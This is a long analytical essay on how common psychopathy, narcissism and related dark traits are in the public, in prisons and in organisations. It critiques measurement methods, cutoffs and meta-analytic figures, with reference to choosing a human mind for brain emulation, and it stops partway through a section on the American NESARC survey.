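# How common psychopathy and other dark personality traits are, in the public and among leaders, and what that means for choosing a mind to upload

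## What the traits are and how a prevalence figure is made

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is the hypothetical copying of a particular person's brain into software that thinks and acts as that person would. If someone gave great power to a copy of a single human mind, a lot would depend on whose mind it was. How likely is it that the template, the person whose brain was copied, would be callous, exploitative or cruel?

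Psychologists have studied such people mostly in terms of three traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Published estimates of how many people have one of these traits range from well under 1% to over 20%. Much of that spread comes from what researchers decided before testing anyone: whom to recruit, which instrument to use, and where to set the cutoff for having the trait.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008, uses the example of a diary to distinguish emulation from imitation. If a program built from someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. To count as "whole brain" by the same definition, a model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the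 original. A copy that faithful would inherit the person's full character, including whatever they had kept out of diaries, interviews and questionnaires. The gap between what a person is like and what a test can detect therefore matters a good deal when choosing a mind to upload.

### Psychopathy, from Cleckley to the checklist

The modern idea of psychopathy goes back to *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. He described people who seemed normal, often charming and intelligent, and had no delusions, but who showed no nervousness, remorse or shame and could not love anyone. Crime did not define the condition (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, 2021). Cleckley thought that many criminals were not psychopaths and that some psychopaths would never commit a crime, though they would still deceive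 people, think only of themselves and fail to follow any plan in life.

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned this portrait into a rating scale, the Psychopathy Checklist, and later into the revised version (PCL-R) that most researchers and courts now use. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the files on them, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, so that totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, which Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, list as follows:

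- Interpersonal: superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation.
- Affective: lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility.
- Lifestyle: a need for stimulation, living off other people, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility.
- Antisocial: poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, criminal versatility.

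The two remaining items, promiscuity and many short-term relationships, count towards the total but belong to no group. Researchers often pair the groups into Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) and Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial). The usual cut-off is 30. A shorter screening version, the PCL:SV, has 12 items, three from each group, and is scored from 0 to 24. A score of 18 or more means probable psychopathy, and 13 to 17 possible psychopathy.

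Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives crime and a disorderly life more weight than Cleckley did. Someone who gets full marks on every interpersonal and affective item, and zero on everything else, scores 16 on the PCL-R, just over half the cut-off. On the PCL:SV the same person scores 12, one point below the threshold for even possible psychopathy. Anyone who scores zero on the antisocial items can reach the cut-off on either scale only with full marks on every other item. Raters can reduce this effect by leaving out items that do not apply and rescaling the total, as Babiak and colleagues did with two of the crime items when they rated business managers.

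In their essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) judge that someone high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2 is probably more dangerous than someone high on both, because a cold manipulator with good self-control stays out of prison and has no reason to see a therapist. This is an informed guess, because there is almost no good data on such people. Researchers have mostly studied psychopathy in inmates. If the guess is right, the standard instrument undercounts the people one would least want to upload.

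### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism

Narcissism is self-importance, entitlement and a need for admiration. Psychiatrists diagnose a severe and lasting form of it as narcissistic personality disorder, while personality researchers treat it as a trait that everyone has to some degree. Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of people with calculated manipulation for one's own ends. The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis brought it into research in 1970. It has no clinical diagnosis, so nobody can count cases of it as they would for a disorder.

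In 2002 Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped these two traits with psychopathy as the dark triad. The three overlap, since all involve using other people, but they differ in ways that would matter in someone with power. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) includes impulsivity and thrill-seeking in its definition of psychopathy, whereas it describes the Machiavellian as strategic and seeking personal gain. A narcissist wants superiority and needs other people to confirm it.

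Later researchers added sadism, which is pleasure in causing or watching other people's suffering, and the four traits are called the dark tetrad. People who score high on one of them tend to score high on the others. Some psychologists attribute this to a shared tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense, which they call the dark factor.

### Who supplies the score

A PCL-R assessment requires a highly trained rater, an interview that typically lasts 90 minutes and a thick file on the person. Prisons and forensic hospitals keep such files, but there are none for ordinary households, so most studies of the general public rely on questionnaires. Of the 15 studies that Sanz-García and colleagues collected, nine used self-report, five used a version of the Psychopathy Checklist and one used a psychiatrist's interview.

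Three families of psychopathy questionnaire come up often. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, whose revised form (PPI-R) has 154 items, measures fearless dominance, self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness. Levenson's Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) has 26 items and separates primary psychopathy, the selfish and manipulative side, from secondary psychopathy, the impulsive side. Hare's Self-Report Psychopathy scale (SRP), which has several versions, follows the four groups of the checklist. The best-known questionnaires for the other two traits are the Narcissistic Personality Inventory for narcissism and the Mach-IV for Machiavellianism. The Short Dark Triad covers all three traits in one form.

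These instruments are not interchangeable. Kennealy, Skeem and Lilienfeld compared the PCL-R with the Psychopathic Personality Inventory in 1,281 offenders because the two supposedly measure the same thing but seem to rest on different ideas of what psychopathy is. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (2025), a review of studies that used both kinds of measure, puts the correlation between total scores on the checklist and on questionnaires at 0.29 to 0.44, which means they share between 8% and 19% of their variance. The correlation is higher for Factor 2, at 0.38 to 0.68. For Factor 1, the callous and manipulative core, some researchers have found less than 3% shared variance. Agreement among the questionnaires also varies widely, with correlations between their total scores ranging from 0.19 to 0.79.

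If scores from two methods correlate at 0.4, both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and each method labels its top 2.3% as psychopathic, only about one in eight of the people labelled by one method would also be labelled by the other. Two studies could therefore report the same prevalence but identify largely different people as psychopathic.

The same review also compared both kinds of score with people's responses to laboratory tasks that involve emotion. Most theories of psychopathy treat dulled emotion as central, so high scorers should respond differently. Across eight studies, the average correlation was −0.03 for clinicians' ratings and 0.03 for questionnaires, neither distinguishable from zero. The studies were few, involved mostly male offenders and used very mixed tasks. They are not conclusive, but they give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

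These traits can also be measured by asking observers. Rico-Bordera and colleagues pooled 24 studies in which friends, partners, relatives or research assistants rated someone who had also filled in a questionnaire. Observer ratings and self-reports correlated at 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. Only one study covered sadism, so its results could not be pooled. This agreement looks higher than that between questionnaires and clinicians, though in many of the studies observers and subjects answered versions of the same questions, which raises agreement. For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, agreement was higher when the observer knew the person better, which is a reason to be cautious about experts' ratings of public figures they have never met.

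Scores from the same source also tend to agree with each other. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype-based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* cites a study of couples with a violent male partner, in which the men's self-reported psychopathy scores predicted how much violence the men admitted to but not how much the women reported. A sensible remedy is to measure the same people with several methods. Dickison and Sellbom (2025) did this with 250 members of the public in *Operationalizing Psychopathy Through a Multi-Method Approach*, and statistically separated out the part of each score that came from the method. Hardly any prevalence study has done this.

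### What concealment does to the numbers

Lying is on the checklist, so psychopaths may lie on questionnaires, which would make prevalence estimates too low. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 45 studies that had given people both a psychopathy questionnaire and a scale designed to catch distorted answers. Higher psychopathy scores went with slightly less "faking good" (a correlation of −0.11), the opposite of what we would expect if high scorers habitually made themselves look better. Higher scores also went with more "faking bad", the reporting of bizarre or unlikely symptoms (0.27).

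Ray and colleagues find this reassuring, and to some extent it is, because people who score high in anonymous research do seem willing to admit to unpleasant things. But a psychopath who lies successfully gets a low psychopathy score and a high faking-good score, which pushes the correlation further below zero. The correlation could therefore be negative whether or not some people were hiding their traits. Candidates for high office, or for uploading, would also have much more to gain from lying than students who fill in a form for course credit. In at least one experiment, people with psychopathic traits were better than others at falsifying their questionnaire scores when they wanted to make a good impression.

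The faking-bad result gets less attention, but it suggests that questionnaires can overcount as well as undercount. The scales that flag faking bad also flag people who answer carelessly or misunderstand the questions. When a trait is rare, even a few such respondents can make up a sizeable part of the group above the cut-off.

Clinicians are harder to fool because they can check a person's story against records. But if nobody ever caught the lie or reported the theft, the rater has only the interview to go on, and concealment again lowers the score. This effect is largest in the general public, where records are thinnest. Even prison records often contain little about the interpersonal and affective items. Observers may rate someone too low because a skilled manipulator hides things from them, or too high because they dislike the person. Althaus and Baumann conclude that interviews and questionnaires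 are both too easy to game, and they want researchers to develop measures that resist manipulation.

### A matter of degree

Prevalence would be simpler to measure if psychopaths were a separate kind of person, as carriers of a particular gene are. There would then be a true number of them, and a cut-off could be judged by how close it came to that number. Psychologists call such a class a taxon, and in the 1970s Paul Meehl and colleagues began developing statistical tests for one, known as taxometric methods.

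One of these methods uses two signs of psychopathy, say irresponsibility and callousness. Researchers rank everyone by irresponsibility, cut the ranking at some point, and calculate how much more callous the people above the cut are, on average, than the people below it. They repeat this with the cut at different points along the ranking. If the sample contains two distinct classes, the difference peaks where the cut separates them best, whereas a continuum produces no such peak.

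For years researchers judged the resulting curves by eye, which could mislead them. When most people score low on a trait and a few score high, the curve rises towards the right even if the trait is continuous, much like the curve a small class would produce. Researchers now simulate two data sets that match the real one in other respects, one with a hidden class and one without, and check which simulated curve the real one resembles more.

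Guay, Ruscio and colleagues did this in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy* (2007), using the PCL-R ratings of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States. Hare was one of the four researchers. Of the prisoners, 927 (19%) scored 30 or more, so if psychopaths formed a class, the sample should have included plenty of them. The curves for the whole scale and for each of its parts matched the simulations without a class.

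Guay and colleagues review several earlier studies that had reported a class. The best known, from 1994, used only the files of 653 patients at a maximum-security institution and found a class only in the Factor 2 items. Another combined 283 schoolchildren with 43 boys referred for severe problems, then added 60 juvenile offenders to improve the odds of detecting a class. Mixing such different groups can create a class that exists only in the sample.

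The pattern extends well beyond psychopathy. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) pooled 317 taxometric findings from 183 articles, and findings that favoured a continuum outnumbered those that favoured a class by five to one. On their index, 0.5 means the data fit simulations of a continuum and of a class equally well, and lower values favour a continuum. The average across all topics was 0.40. For the group of personality disorders that includes psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder, it was 0.30, among the clearest results in the literature. One of the pooled studies, Beller and Bosse (2017), also found a continuum for Machiavellianism.

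These tests rely on behaviour and self-description, and Guay and colleagues acknowledge that measures closer to the biology might still reveal a distinct class of psychopaths. Until somebody finds one, they advise describing people as "high on measures of psychopathy" rather than calling them psychopaths.

### What a cut-off does

If the trait is continuous, a prevalence figure is the share of a sample that scored at or above a line somebody chose. Hare proposed 30 on the PCL-R as close enough to the typical psychopath, and also accepted that there were good arguments for using the full range of scores. Some researchers use 25 for a milder category. In a meta-analysis of homicide offenders that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, moving the line from 30 to 25 raised the share with psychopathy from 27.8% to 34.4%. The studies of the general public that they collected use a whole assortment of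 lines:

| Instrument | Source of the score | Cut-offs in studies of the general public |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Trained rater, interview and records | 30 of 40 (25 for a milder category) |
| PCL:SV | Trained rater, mainly interview | 18 of 24 (13 for possible psychopathy) |
| PPI-R | Questionnaire | T score of 65 or more |
| SRP | Questionnaire | T score above 70 |
| LSRP | Questionnaire | T score above 70, or a score of 3 or more on at least 8 of the 16 primary items |

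The T scores in the table need some explanation. A questionnaire total of, say, 310 means nothing by itself, so researchers express it relative to a reference sample. If that sample has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a raw score *x* becomes

T = 50 + 10 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

A T score of 65 is one and a half standard deviations above the average, and 70 is two. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 6.7% of the reference sample scores above 65 and about 2.3% above 70.

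Those percentages come only from the shape of the normal curve, so they would be the same for psychopathy, shyness or any other trait. Even if everyone in the reference sample had very little of the trait, 2.3% of them would still score above 70. Real scores on dark traits often bunch at the low end with a long tail above, and converting them to T scores doesn't change that shape, so the actual shares will differ somewhat from these percentages. But if a study tests ordinary people, uses a cut-off of T 65 and reports that 6 or 7% of them are psychopaths, the result mostly shows that they resemble the reference sample.

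T scores are more informative when the group under study differs from the reference sample. Suppose members of a profession average 55 instead of 50, with the same spread. The difference is modest, and most members would be indistinguishable from anyone else. Yet 15.9% of them would score above 65, which is 2.4 times the share in the reference sample, and 6.7% would score above 70, which is 2.9 times the share. So for the same shift in the average, a higher cutoff gives a lower prevalence but a higher ratio to the reference sample.

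Instead of choosing a cutoff score, three of the 15 studies used a computer program to sort people into groups with similar answers, then called the highest-scoring group psychopathic. This is less objective than it sounds, because such programs will generally divide people into groups even when the trait is a continuum. The size of the top group then depends on the program's settings and on who was in the sample.

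The choice of instrument and cutoff can greatly affect a prevalence figure. Sanz-García and colleagues calculated that the average prevalence of psychopathy in the general adult population was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its screening version, and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments.

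## Psychopathy in the general population, from the British household survey to the pooled estimate

The average of 1.2% for studies that used the checklists comes from only 1,579 people. The largest group, 638 adults, took part in a survey of private households in England, Wales and Scotland. That survey is still the closest psychologists have come to a proper count of psychopathy in the public. When Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009) published the results in *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain*, they knew of no earlier survey that had used a standardised measure of psychopathy on a representative sample.

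### The British household survey

Interviewers screened 8,886 adults, and researchers then interviewed 638 of them, aged 16 to 74, with the PCL:SV, the 12-item version of the checklist. Giving all 8,886 that interview would have been expensive, and most scores would have been near zero. In a two-phase design like this, researchers interview a larger share of the people whose screening answers suggest a problem, then weight the results to correct for having oversampled them.

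An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. Suppose that 900 out of 9,000 people screen positive, and the team interviews half of them and one in 40 of the 8,100 who screen negative. Each interviewee then stands for two people if they screened positive and 40 if they screened negative. A high scorer therefore adds 0.02 percentage points to the estimated prevalence if they are in the positive group, but 0.44 points if they are in the negative group. When a condition is this rare, one or two unexpected cases in the low-risk group can change the estimate substantially.

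After weighting, Coid and colleagues estimated that 0.6% of adults would score 13 or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. About 71% of the population showed no psychopathic traits. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, and only one interviewee scored above 18.

The 0.6% often quoted as the share of psychopaths in Britain is the share who scored 13 or more, the threshold for possible psychopathy. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) puts the British figure for probable psychopathy, a score of 18 or more, at 0.1%. Lowering the threshold from 13 to 11 raises the share to 2.3%, nearly a fourfold increase for two points on a 24-point scale.

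*Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) cites a later analysis of British data by Coid and Yang, in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share. This is some evidence that the interviews identified an unusual group, but it is weaker than it looks. Violent behaviour also raises a person's score on the checklist's antisocial items, and so few people score this high that a handful of very violent interviewees could produce much of the effect.

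### What the survey could have missed

The interviewers had no outside records to check answers against, so they learned about past offences only if the person mentioned them. Many more people score 11 than 13, so small scoring errors can change the estimate a lot. If the lack of records led interviewers to score everyone near the cutoff two points too low, the true share at 13 would be 2.3% instead of 0.6%.

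Some people refused to be interviewed. Weights can correct for this if refusers differ from participants in known ways, such as age or sex, but not if they differ in callousness, which nobody had measured. A long-running Canadian study suggests who is likely to be missing. Robitaille, Checknita and colleagues (2017), in *A prospective, longitudinal, study of men with borderline personality disorder*, interviewed 319 men in their early thirties and compared them with 424 potential participants they did not interview. Teachers and earlier surveys had already provided information on both groups. The men who were not interviewed had behaved worse at primary school and been more delinquent as teenagers, although their adult criminal records were no worse. If Britain was similar, refusals made the estimate too low.

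The survey also covered only private households, so it left out prisons, hospitals, hostels and people sleeping rough. Roughly one or two British adults in a thousand are in prison at any time. If a quarter of them reached the cut-off, including them would raise the national figure by at most 0.05 percentage points. That is small compared with 0.6%, but not compared with the 0.1% at the higher cut-off. The household figure is probably more useful for choosing a template anyway, since candidates would presumably come from households.

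Errors could also have raised the figure. If interviewers wrongly gave a score of 13 or more to just three people in a thousand, half of the published 0.6% would be a mistake. But the lack of records and the refusals both lower the figure, and they seem likely to have a larger effect, so the true share scoring 13 or more is more likely to be above 0.6% than below it, though probably not ten times as high.

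### Two North American samples

The closest American counterpart, a 2008 study by Neumann and Hare, used the same 12-item checklist with 514 adults. In this sample, 1.2% (six people) scored 13 or more, twice the British figure, and 0.2% (one person) scored 18 or more. A simple 95% interval around the 1.2% runs from about 0.5% to 2.5%. This overlaps heavily with the British interval, so the two studies give no good reason to think that Americans are more psychopathic than the British.

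The samples also differ in age and sex. The Americans were all between 18 and 40, whereas the British survey included people up to 74. Psychopathy scores tend to fall with age, so this difference would push the American figure up. Only 38% of the Americans were men, against 43% of the British interviewees, which would push it down. Six people above the cutoff are too few to show how much either difference mattered.

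The Canadian study that compared interviewed and missing men also gave its participants the full PCL-R. Robitaille and colleagues drew them from two groups of Quebec boys followed since kindergarten. They deliberately included many men who had been criminally charged between the ages of 18 and 24, about a third of the final sample, and added a random selection of men who had not. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists interviewed the men. After the researchers excluded eight with severe mental illness, 311 remained, and 17 of them (5.5%) scored 30 or more.

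They then divided the men into those with antisocial or borderline personality disorder and those with neither. Antisocial personality disorder involves a long-standing pattern of breaking rules and disregarding other people's rights, while borderline personality disorder involves unstable moods and relationships. Fifteen of the 86 men with one or both disorders reached the cut-off for psychopathy, compared with only two of the 224 men with neither. The men with neither disorder averaged about 3 out of 40.

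Sanz-García and colleagues used only those 224 men when they pooled studies of the general population in 2021. The full sample contained far too many offenders to represent the public, but antisocial personality disorder overlaps so much with psychopathy that excluding everyone who has it removes most people with psychopathy. Neither the 5.5% for the full sample nor the 0.9% for the men without a disorder is therefore an estimate for ordinary Canadian men.

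### How the pooled estimate came to 4.5%

The 2021 meta-analysis was the first attempt to average the whole literature. Sanz-García and colleagues found 157 publications in three databases and included 15 studies. They excluded 23 papers that tested ordinary adults but did not report how many were psychopaths. One of these covered 33,016 people in 58 countries. Its researchers counted how many people scored high on each of the four groups of psychopathic traits, but did not specify how many of the four a person needed to score high on to count as a psychopath.

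One of the 15 studies tested both members of the public and students, so there were 16 samples, with 11,497 people in total. Prevalence ranged from 0% to 21% across the samples. The pooled average was 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%.

Averages like this are easiest to interpret when the studies measured roughly the same thing and their results differ mainly by chance. Meta-analysts check this with I², the share of the variation between studies that chance in sampling cannot explain, which was 97.4% here. Almost all of the spread between 0% and 21% therefore comes from real differences between the studies in their participants and their methods of identifying psychopaths. The confidence interval shows only how uncertain the average is, so a seventeenth study could easily produce a result well outside it.

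The pooled average depends heavily on the mix of samples. Sanz-García and colleagues report averages of 1.9% for community samples (interval 0% to 5%), 8.1% for university students (5.7% to 10.6%) and 12.9% for people recruited through organisations (3.2% to 24.7%). Students supplied seven of the 16 samples and 41% of the people, far more than their share of the adult population. With fewer student samples, the average would have been lower.

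Researchers did not use the same instruments on each kind of sample, so the results don't show that students are four times as psychopathic as other people. The table sorts all 11,497 people by where they came from and how researchers assessed them.

| Type of sample | Checklist | Questionnaire | Psychiatrist's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 3 samples, 1,376 people | 2 samples, 2,711 people | 1 sample, 2,036 people |
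| University students | none | 7 samples, 4,706 people | none |
| Organisations | 1 sample, 203 people | 2 samples, 465 people | none |

None of the student studies used a checklist, so the student average comes entirely from instruments that tend to give high figures. In one study, 12% of students qualified as psychopaths under the rule based on eight of Levenson's 16 primary items. Sanz-García and colleagues later pointed out that this rule had not been validated. Students are also young, and some courses may attract more callous people than others. In one study mentioned in the meta-analysis, business students scored higher than psychology students on every part of Hare's questionnaire.

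Sanz-García and colleagues tried to separate the effects of instrument and type of sample by putting both into the same regression. Type of sample remained statistically significant, and instrument narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). I wouldn't read much into this, because the regression had only 16 data points, and none of them came from students assessed with a checklist.

Estimates from the community samples also differ. In the largest, psychiatrists assessed 2,036 residents of a Swedish town in 1972, using an interview of unknown reliability, and diagnosed about 6% as psychopathic. That is sixty times the British figure at the higher cut-off, though both studies sampled ordinary residents. The Swedish psychiatrists and British interviewers seem much more likely to have meant different things by psychopathy than to have studied populations that differed so much.

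A more basic weakness is that researchers in 12 of the 15 studies took whoever was easy to reach instead of drawing people at random. We can't estimate the rate in the public from such a sample, however large, unless the people in it resemble everyone else.

### The 12.9% for organisations

This figure gets attention because it seems to confirm that business attracts psychopaths. It comes from three samples totaling 668 people: 203 American managers and executives, 261 Australian supply professionals, and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency. The 21% at the top of the range comes from the supply professionals.

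Each study used a different instrument and cutoff. The study of managers used a cutoff of 30 on the PCL-R, the study of supply professionals used a T score of 65 on a questionnaire, and the study of the advertising agency used a T score above 70 on Levenson's questionnaire. Even if all three organisations had been typical of the general population, these studies would have reported quite different rates.

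The label "organisations" can also mislead. At the advertising agency, 48% of the people were low-level employees, and only about 20 of the 204 were senior managers. The 12.9% is therefore not a rate for leaders, and its interval, from 3.2% to 24.7%, is too wide for it to be a useful rate for employees. Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution about this figure.

### What is inside the 1.2%

Replacing the 4.5% with the checklist average would remove the questionnaires and their arbitrary cutoffs, but the same problem would remain on a smaller scale. The text of the meta-analysis reports five checklist studies, but its table lists four: the British household survey, the American sample of 514, the 224 Canadian men without antisocial or borderline personality disorder, and the 203 American managers. Hare co-authored three of the four.

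Managers are not a sample of the public, and the Canadian men had gone through a filter that removed most potential psychopaths. According to the table, Sanz-García and colleagues also used different cut-offs on the same instrument, 18 for British interviewees and 13 for Americans. The American figure at 13 and the pooled checklist figure are both 1.2% by coincidence.

If we leave out the managers but keep the cut-offs as they are, about nine of the remaining 1,376 people, or 0.65%, count as psychopaths. If we also raise the American cut-off to 18, about four people remain, one British, one American and two Canadian. In their 2022 paper, Sanz-García and colleagues calculated a weighted average of 0.27% for these three samples. These two defensible changes make the calculation more consistent and cut the best-known checklist figure by more than three quarters.

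An estimate that depends on four people is imprecise. If we treat the three samples as one random sample, which is generous, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.7%. The interval also ignores the concealment, the refusals and the filtering of the Canadian men, all of which would make the true figure higher. I would not use the 0.27% to two decimal places, but I would take it as a sign that people who meet the full criteria are rare, probably well under 1% of the public.

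Most of the people behind the pooled 1.2% had taken the shorter version of the PCL-R, and the researchers had used more than one cut-off. Later researchers have not always noticed this. *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* (2024) compares 590 psychiatric patients who had come through the courts with the general population. It contrasts the 7.49% of patients who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with the pooled 1.2%, which it describes as coming from the same tool and the same cut-off.

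### One Spanish sample, six definitions

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how it is defined. To isolate that effect, Sanz-García and colleagues' 2022 study applied different definitions to the same 682 Spanish adults, aged 18 to 84. They had all filled in the NEO PI-R, a 240-item questionnaire that measures 30 ordinary personality traits, such as altruism, modesty and excitement-seeking.

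The researchers translated six accounts of psychopathy into these traits. One was based on Hare's checklist. Another was based on Scott Lilienfeld's inventory, the PPI-R, in which psychopathy includes some advantages, such as calm under stress. A third used the triarchic model, which combines boldness, meanness and disinhibition. A fourth came from the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, which treats psychopathy as a variant of antisocial personality disorder. The last two used the traits most consistently associated with psychopathy in earlier research, and did not follow any one theory.

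A person counted as having a psychopathic trait if they scored at least one standard deviation from the average in the relevant direction, for example below it on altruism. They needed about 75% of the listed traits to count as a clinical case, roughly equivalent to scoring 30 out of 40 on the PCL-R, and about 60% to count as a subclinical case. Five of the six definitions worked this way, while the DSM-5 definition followed the manual's own rules. Where a theory divides psychopathy into several parts, the person also needed at least one trait from each part.

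| Definition | Clinical psychopathy | Subclinical psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Traits from meta-analyses | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Traits consistent across three methods | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hare's checklist | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Lilienfeld's inventory | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Triarchic model | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| DSM-5 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Average | 0.55% | 1.65% |

The six definitions all give clinical figures of 1% or lower, even though they share only two traits, low altruism and low dutifulness. The subclinical figures vary more. Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that alarming claims about psychopaths being all around us deserve scepticism. They also applied the DSM-5 definition to another questionnaire, completed by 1,052 Spaniards, and found that nobody met even the subclinical criteria.

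This does not entirely settle the matter, because the method makes low figures likely. If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of people are at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction on any one trait. If the 12 traits in the Hare-based definition were independent, fewer than one person in 100,000 would be that extreme on nine or more of them. The actual rate was 0.4%, or about three people, because the traits tend to go together. So the result is informative, unlike the rate from a T-score cut-off applied to the reference sample itself. But requiring only half of the traits, or less extreme scores, would have identified many more psychopaths.

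The recruitment method may also have kept the numbers down. Psychology students invited their own relatives and friends and gave them the questionnaire in person. People may be less candid about manipulation and coldness when a relative or friend collects the form, and someone who has fallen out with their family is less likely to be invited. Some of the trait scales were also unreliable, including those for impulsivity and tender-mindedness.

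The Spanish study shows fairly well that the choice between rival theories of psychopathy accounts for little of the huge range of published prevalence estimates. With a strict rule, all six theories gave low estimates. The rule for combining traits and setting a cutoff seems to matter much more than which list of traits a researcher starts from.

Research from 2024 onwards has mostly reused older figures or defined psychopathy relative to the people tested. *Prevalence of Dangerousness to the Public, Criminogenic Risk Factors and Psychopathic Traits* (2024), a study of people who had committed offences against their parents, uses 1% as the rate in the general population. In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (2025), the "very high-psychopathy" group consists of people who scored above the 95th percentile on a questionnaire. That is a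 sensible way to find participants for an experiment, but it would classify one person in twenty as highly psychopathic in any population. In January 2026, Chinchilla and colleagues still relied on British data for the share of psychopaths in the public.

### Men and women

In the 2021 meta-analysis, the average prevalence was 7.9% in men and 2.9% in women, with wide intervals of 1.6% to 15.8% for men and 0.5% to 5.9% for women. Both averages are much higher than any rate from the checklist surveys of the public, so the ratio between them, about 2.7, is more interesting than the levels. Only seven of the 15 studies reported results for men and women separately or tested only men. The 1972 Swedish study, with rates of 8.2% for men and 3.1% for women, supplied 44% of the people in this comparison, and three of the other studies tested students.

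The British ratio of four to one also suggests a higher rate in men, but it is based on very few cases, and the confidence intervals for men and women overlapped. In Spain, Sanz-García and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes under any of the six definitions. Under the one based on Hare's checklist, the rate for clinical and subclinical cases together was 2.6% in women and 1.0% in men, or only about ten women and three men. A sample of 682 is too small to reliably detect a twofold difference in a condition this rare, so the Spanish result is only weak evidence against the others.

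Hare developed the checklist mainly with male offenders, so it may miss psychopathic women who express the same traits in other ways. If it does, part of the measured sex difference comes from the checklist itself. I would guess that the difference is real, since it appears with both interviews and questionnaires, and that psychopathy is about two or three times as common in men, but there is little evidence for any particular ratio.

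### Prisoners as a comparison

Prison studies almost all use the PCL-R or its screening version, so their definitions vary less than those in studies of the public, but their rates still differ. Hare's 1991 manual reported that 25% of 1,200 men in Canadian prisons scored 30 or more. The 2003 edition reported 15.7% of 5,408 men in North American prisons. Guay and colleagues reported 19%, apparently from the same sample minus 543 men with missing information. Removing those men cannot fully explain the higher rate, because 15.7% of 5,408 is about 849 men, whereas 19% of the remaining 4,865 is more than 900. Something else about the scoring or the sample must have changed.

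Sanz-García and colleagues consider 15% to 25% the most reasonable range for psychopathy among male prisoners and 10% to 12% among female prisoners. The gap between the sexes is smaller in prison than in the public, possibly because courts imprison far fewer women, so those they do imprison are a more unusual group. Prison figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating the sex ratio in the public.

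Rates also seem to be lower in European prisons than in North American ones, and European researchers often use a lower cut-off, 25 instead of 30. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (2024), a pilot study with 35 German-speaking men, shows how much the cut-off affects the rate. One man scored 30 or more and another four scored between 25 and 29, so 3% of the group were psychopaths by the American standard and 14% by the European one. The median score was 17.

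At equivalent cutoffs, a score of 30 on the full checklist or 18 on the short one, psychopathy is more than fifty times as common among male prisoners as in the three community samples that average 0.27%. With the pooled estimate of 1.2%, the ratio would be between 13 and 21. Both ratios overstate how much more callous prisoners are than other people, because prisoners get points for the offences that put them in prison, and their thick files give raters evidence for more points.

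## Narcissistic personality disorder in the American national survey

Estimates of psychopathy in the public are based on a handful of cases. The best-known figure for narcissistic personality disorder comes from interviews with 34,653 Americans, a sample large enough that chance has little effect on the estimate. But two teams scored the same survey and got rates of 6.2% and about 1%.

### How the survey reached 6.2%

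An American government agency, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, ran the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC) to study drinking and the mental disorders that often accompany it. Grant and Dawson (2006), in *Introduction to the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions*, call it the largest study ever of how such disorders occur together. In the first wave, in 2001 and 2002, interviewers questioned 43,093 adults but did not ask about narcissism. They asked about it in the second wave, in 2004 and 2005, when they interviewed 34,653 of the same people again.

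Stinson, Dawson and colleagues (2008) published the results in *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder*. About 70% of the people selected for the survey took part in both waves. Those who dropped out between the waves did not differ significantly from the rest in age, sex or first-wave diagnoses, but nobody could make that comparison for the 19% who had refused at the start. The survey also left out people in prison or hospital.

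The interviewers were experienced but had no clinical training. They read out fixed questions and recorded the answers, whereas a clinician can probe a vague reply or form a view of the person's manner. Eighteen of the questions covered the nine symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder in DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual then in use:

- a grandiose sense of self-importance
- fantasies of unlimited success, power or brilliance
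- a belief in being special
- a need for excessive admiration
- a sense of entitlement
- exploiting other people
- lack of empathy
- envy, or a belief that others are envious
- arrogance

Respondents had to say how they had felt or acted most of the time throughout their lives, ignoring periods when they were depressed, manic, drinking heavily or ill. Anyone with at least five of the nine symptoms received the diagnosis if at least one symptom had caused problems in their social life or at work.

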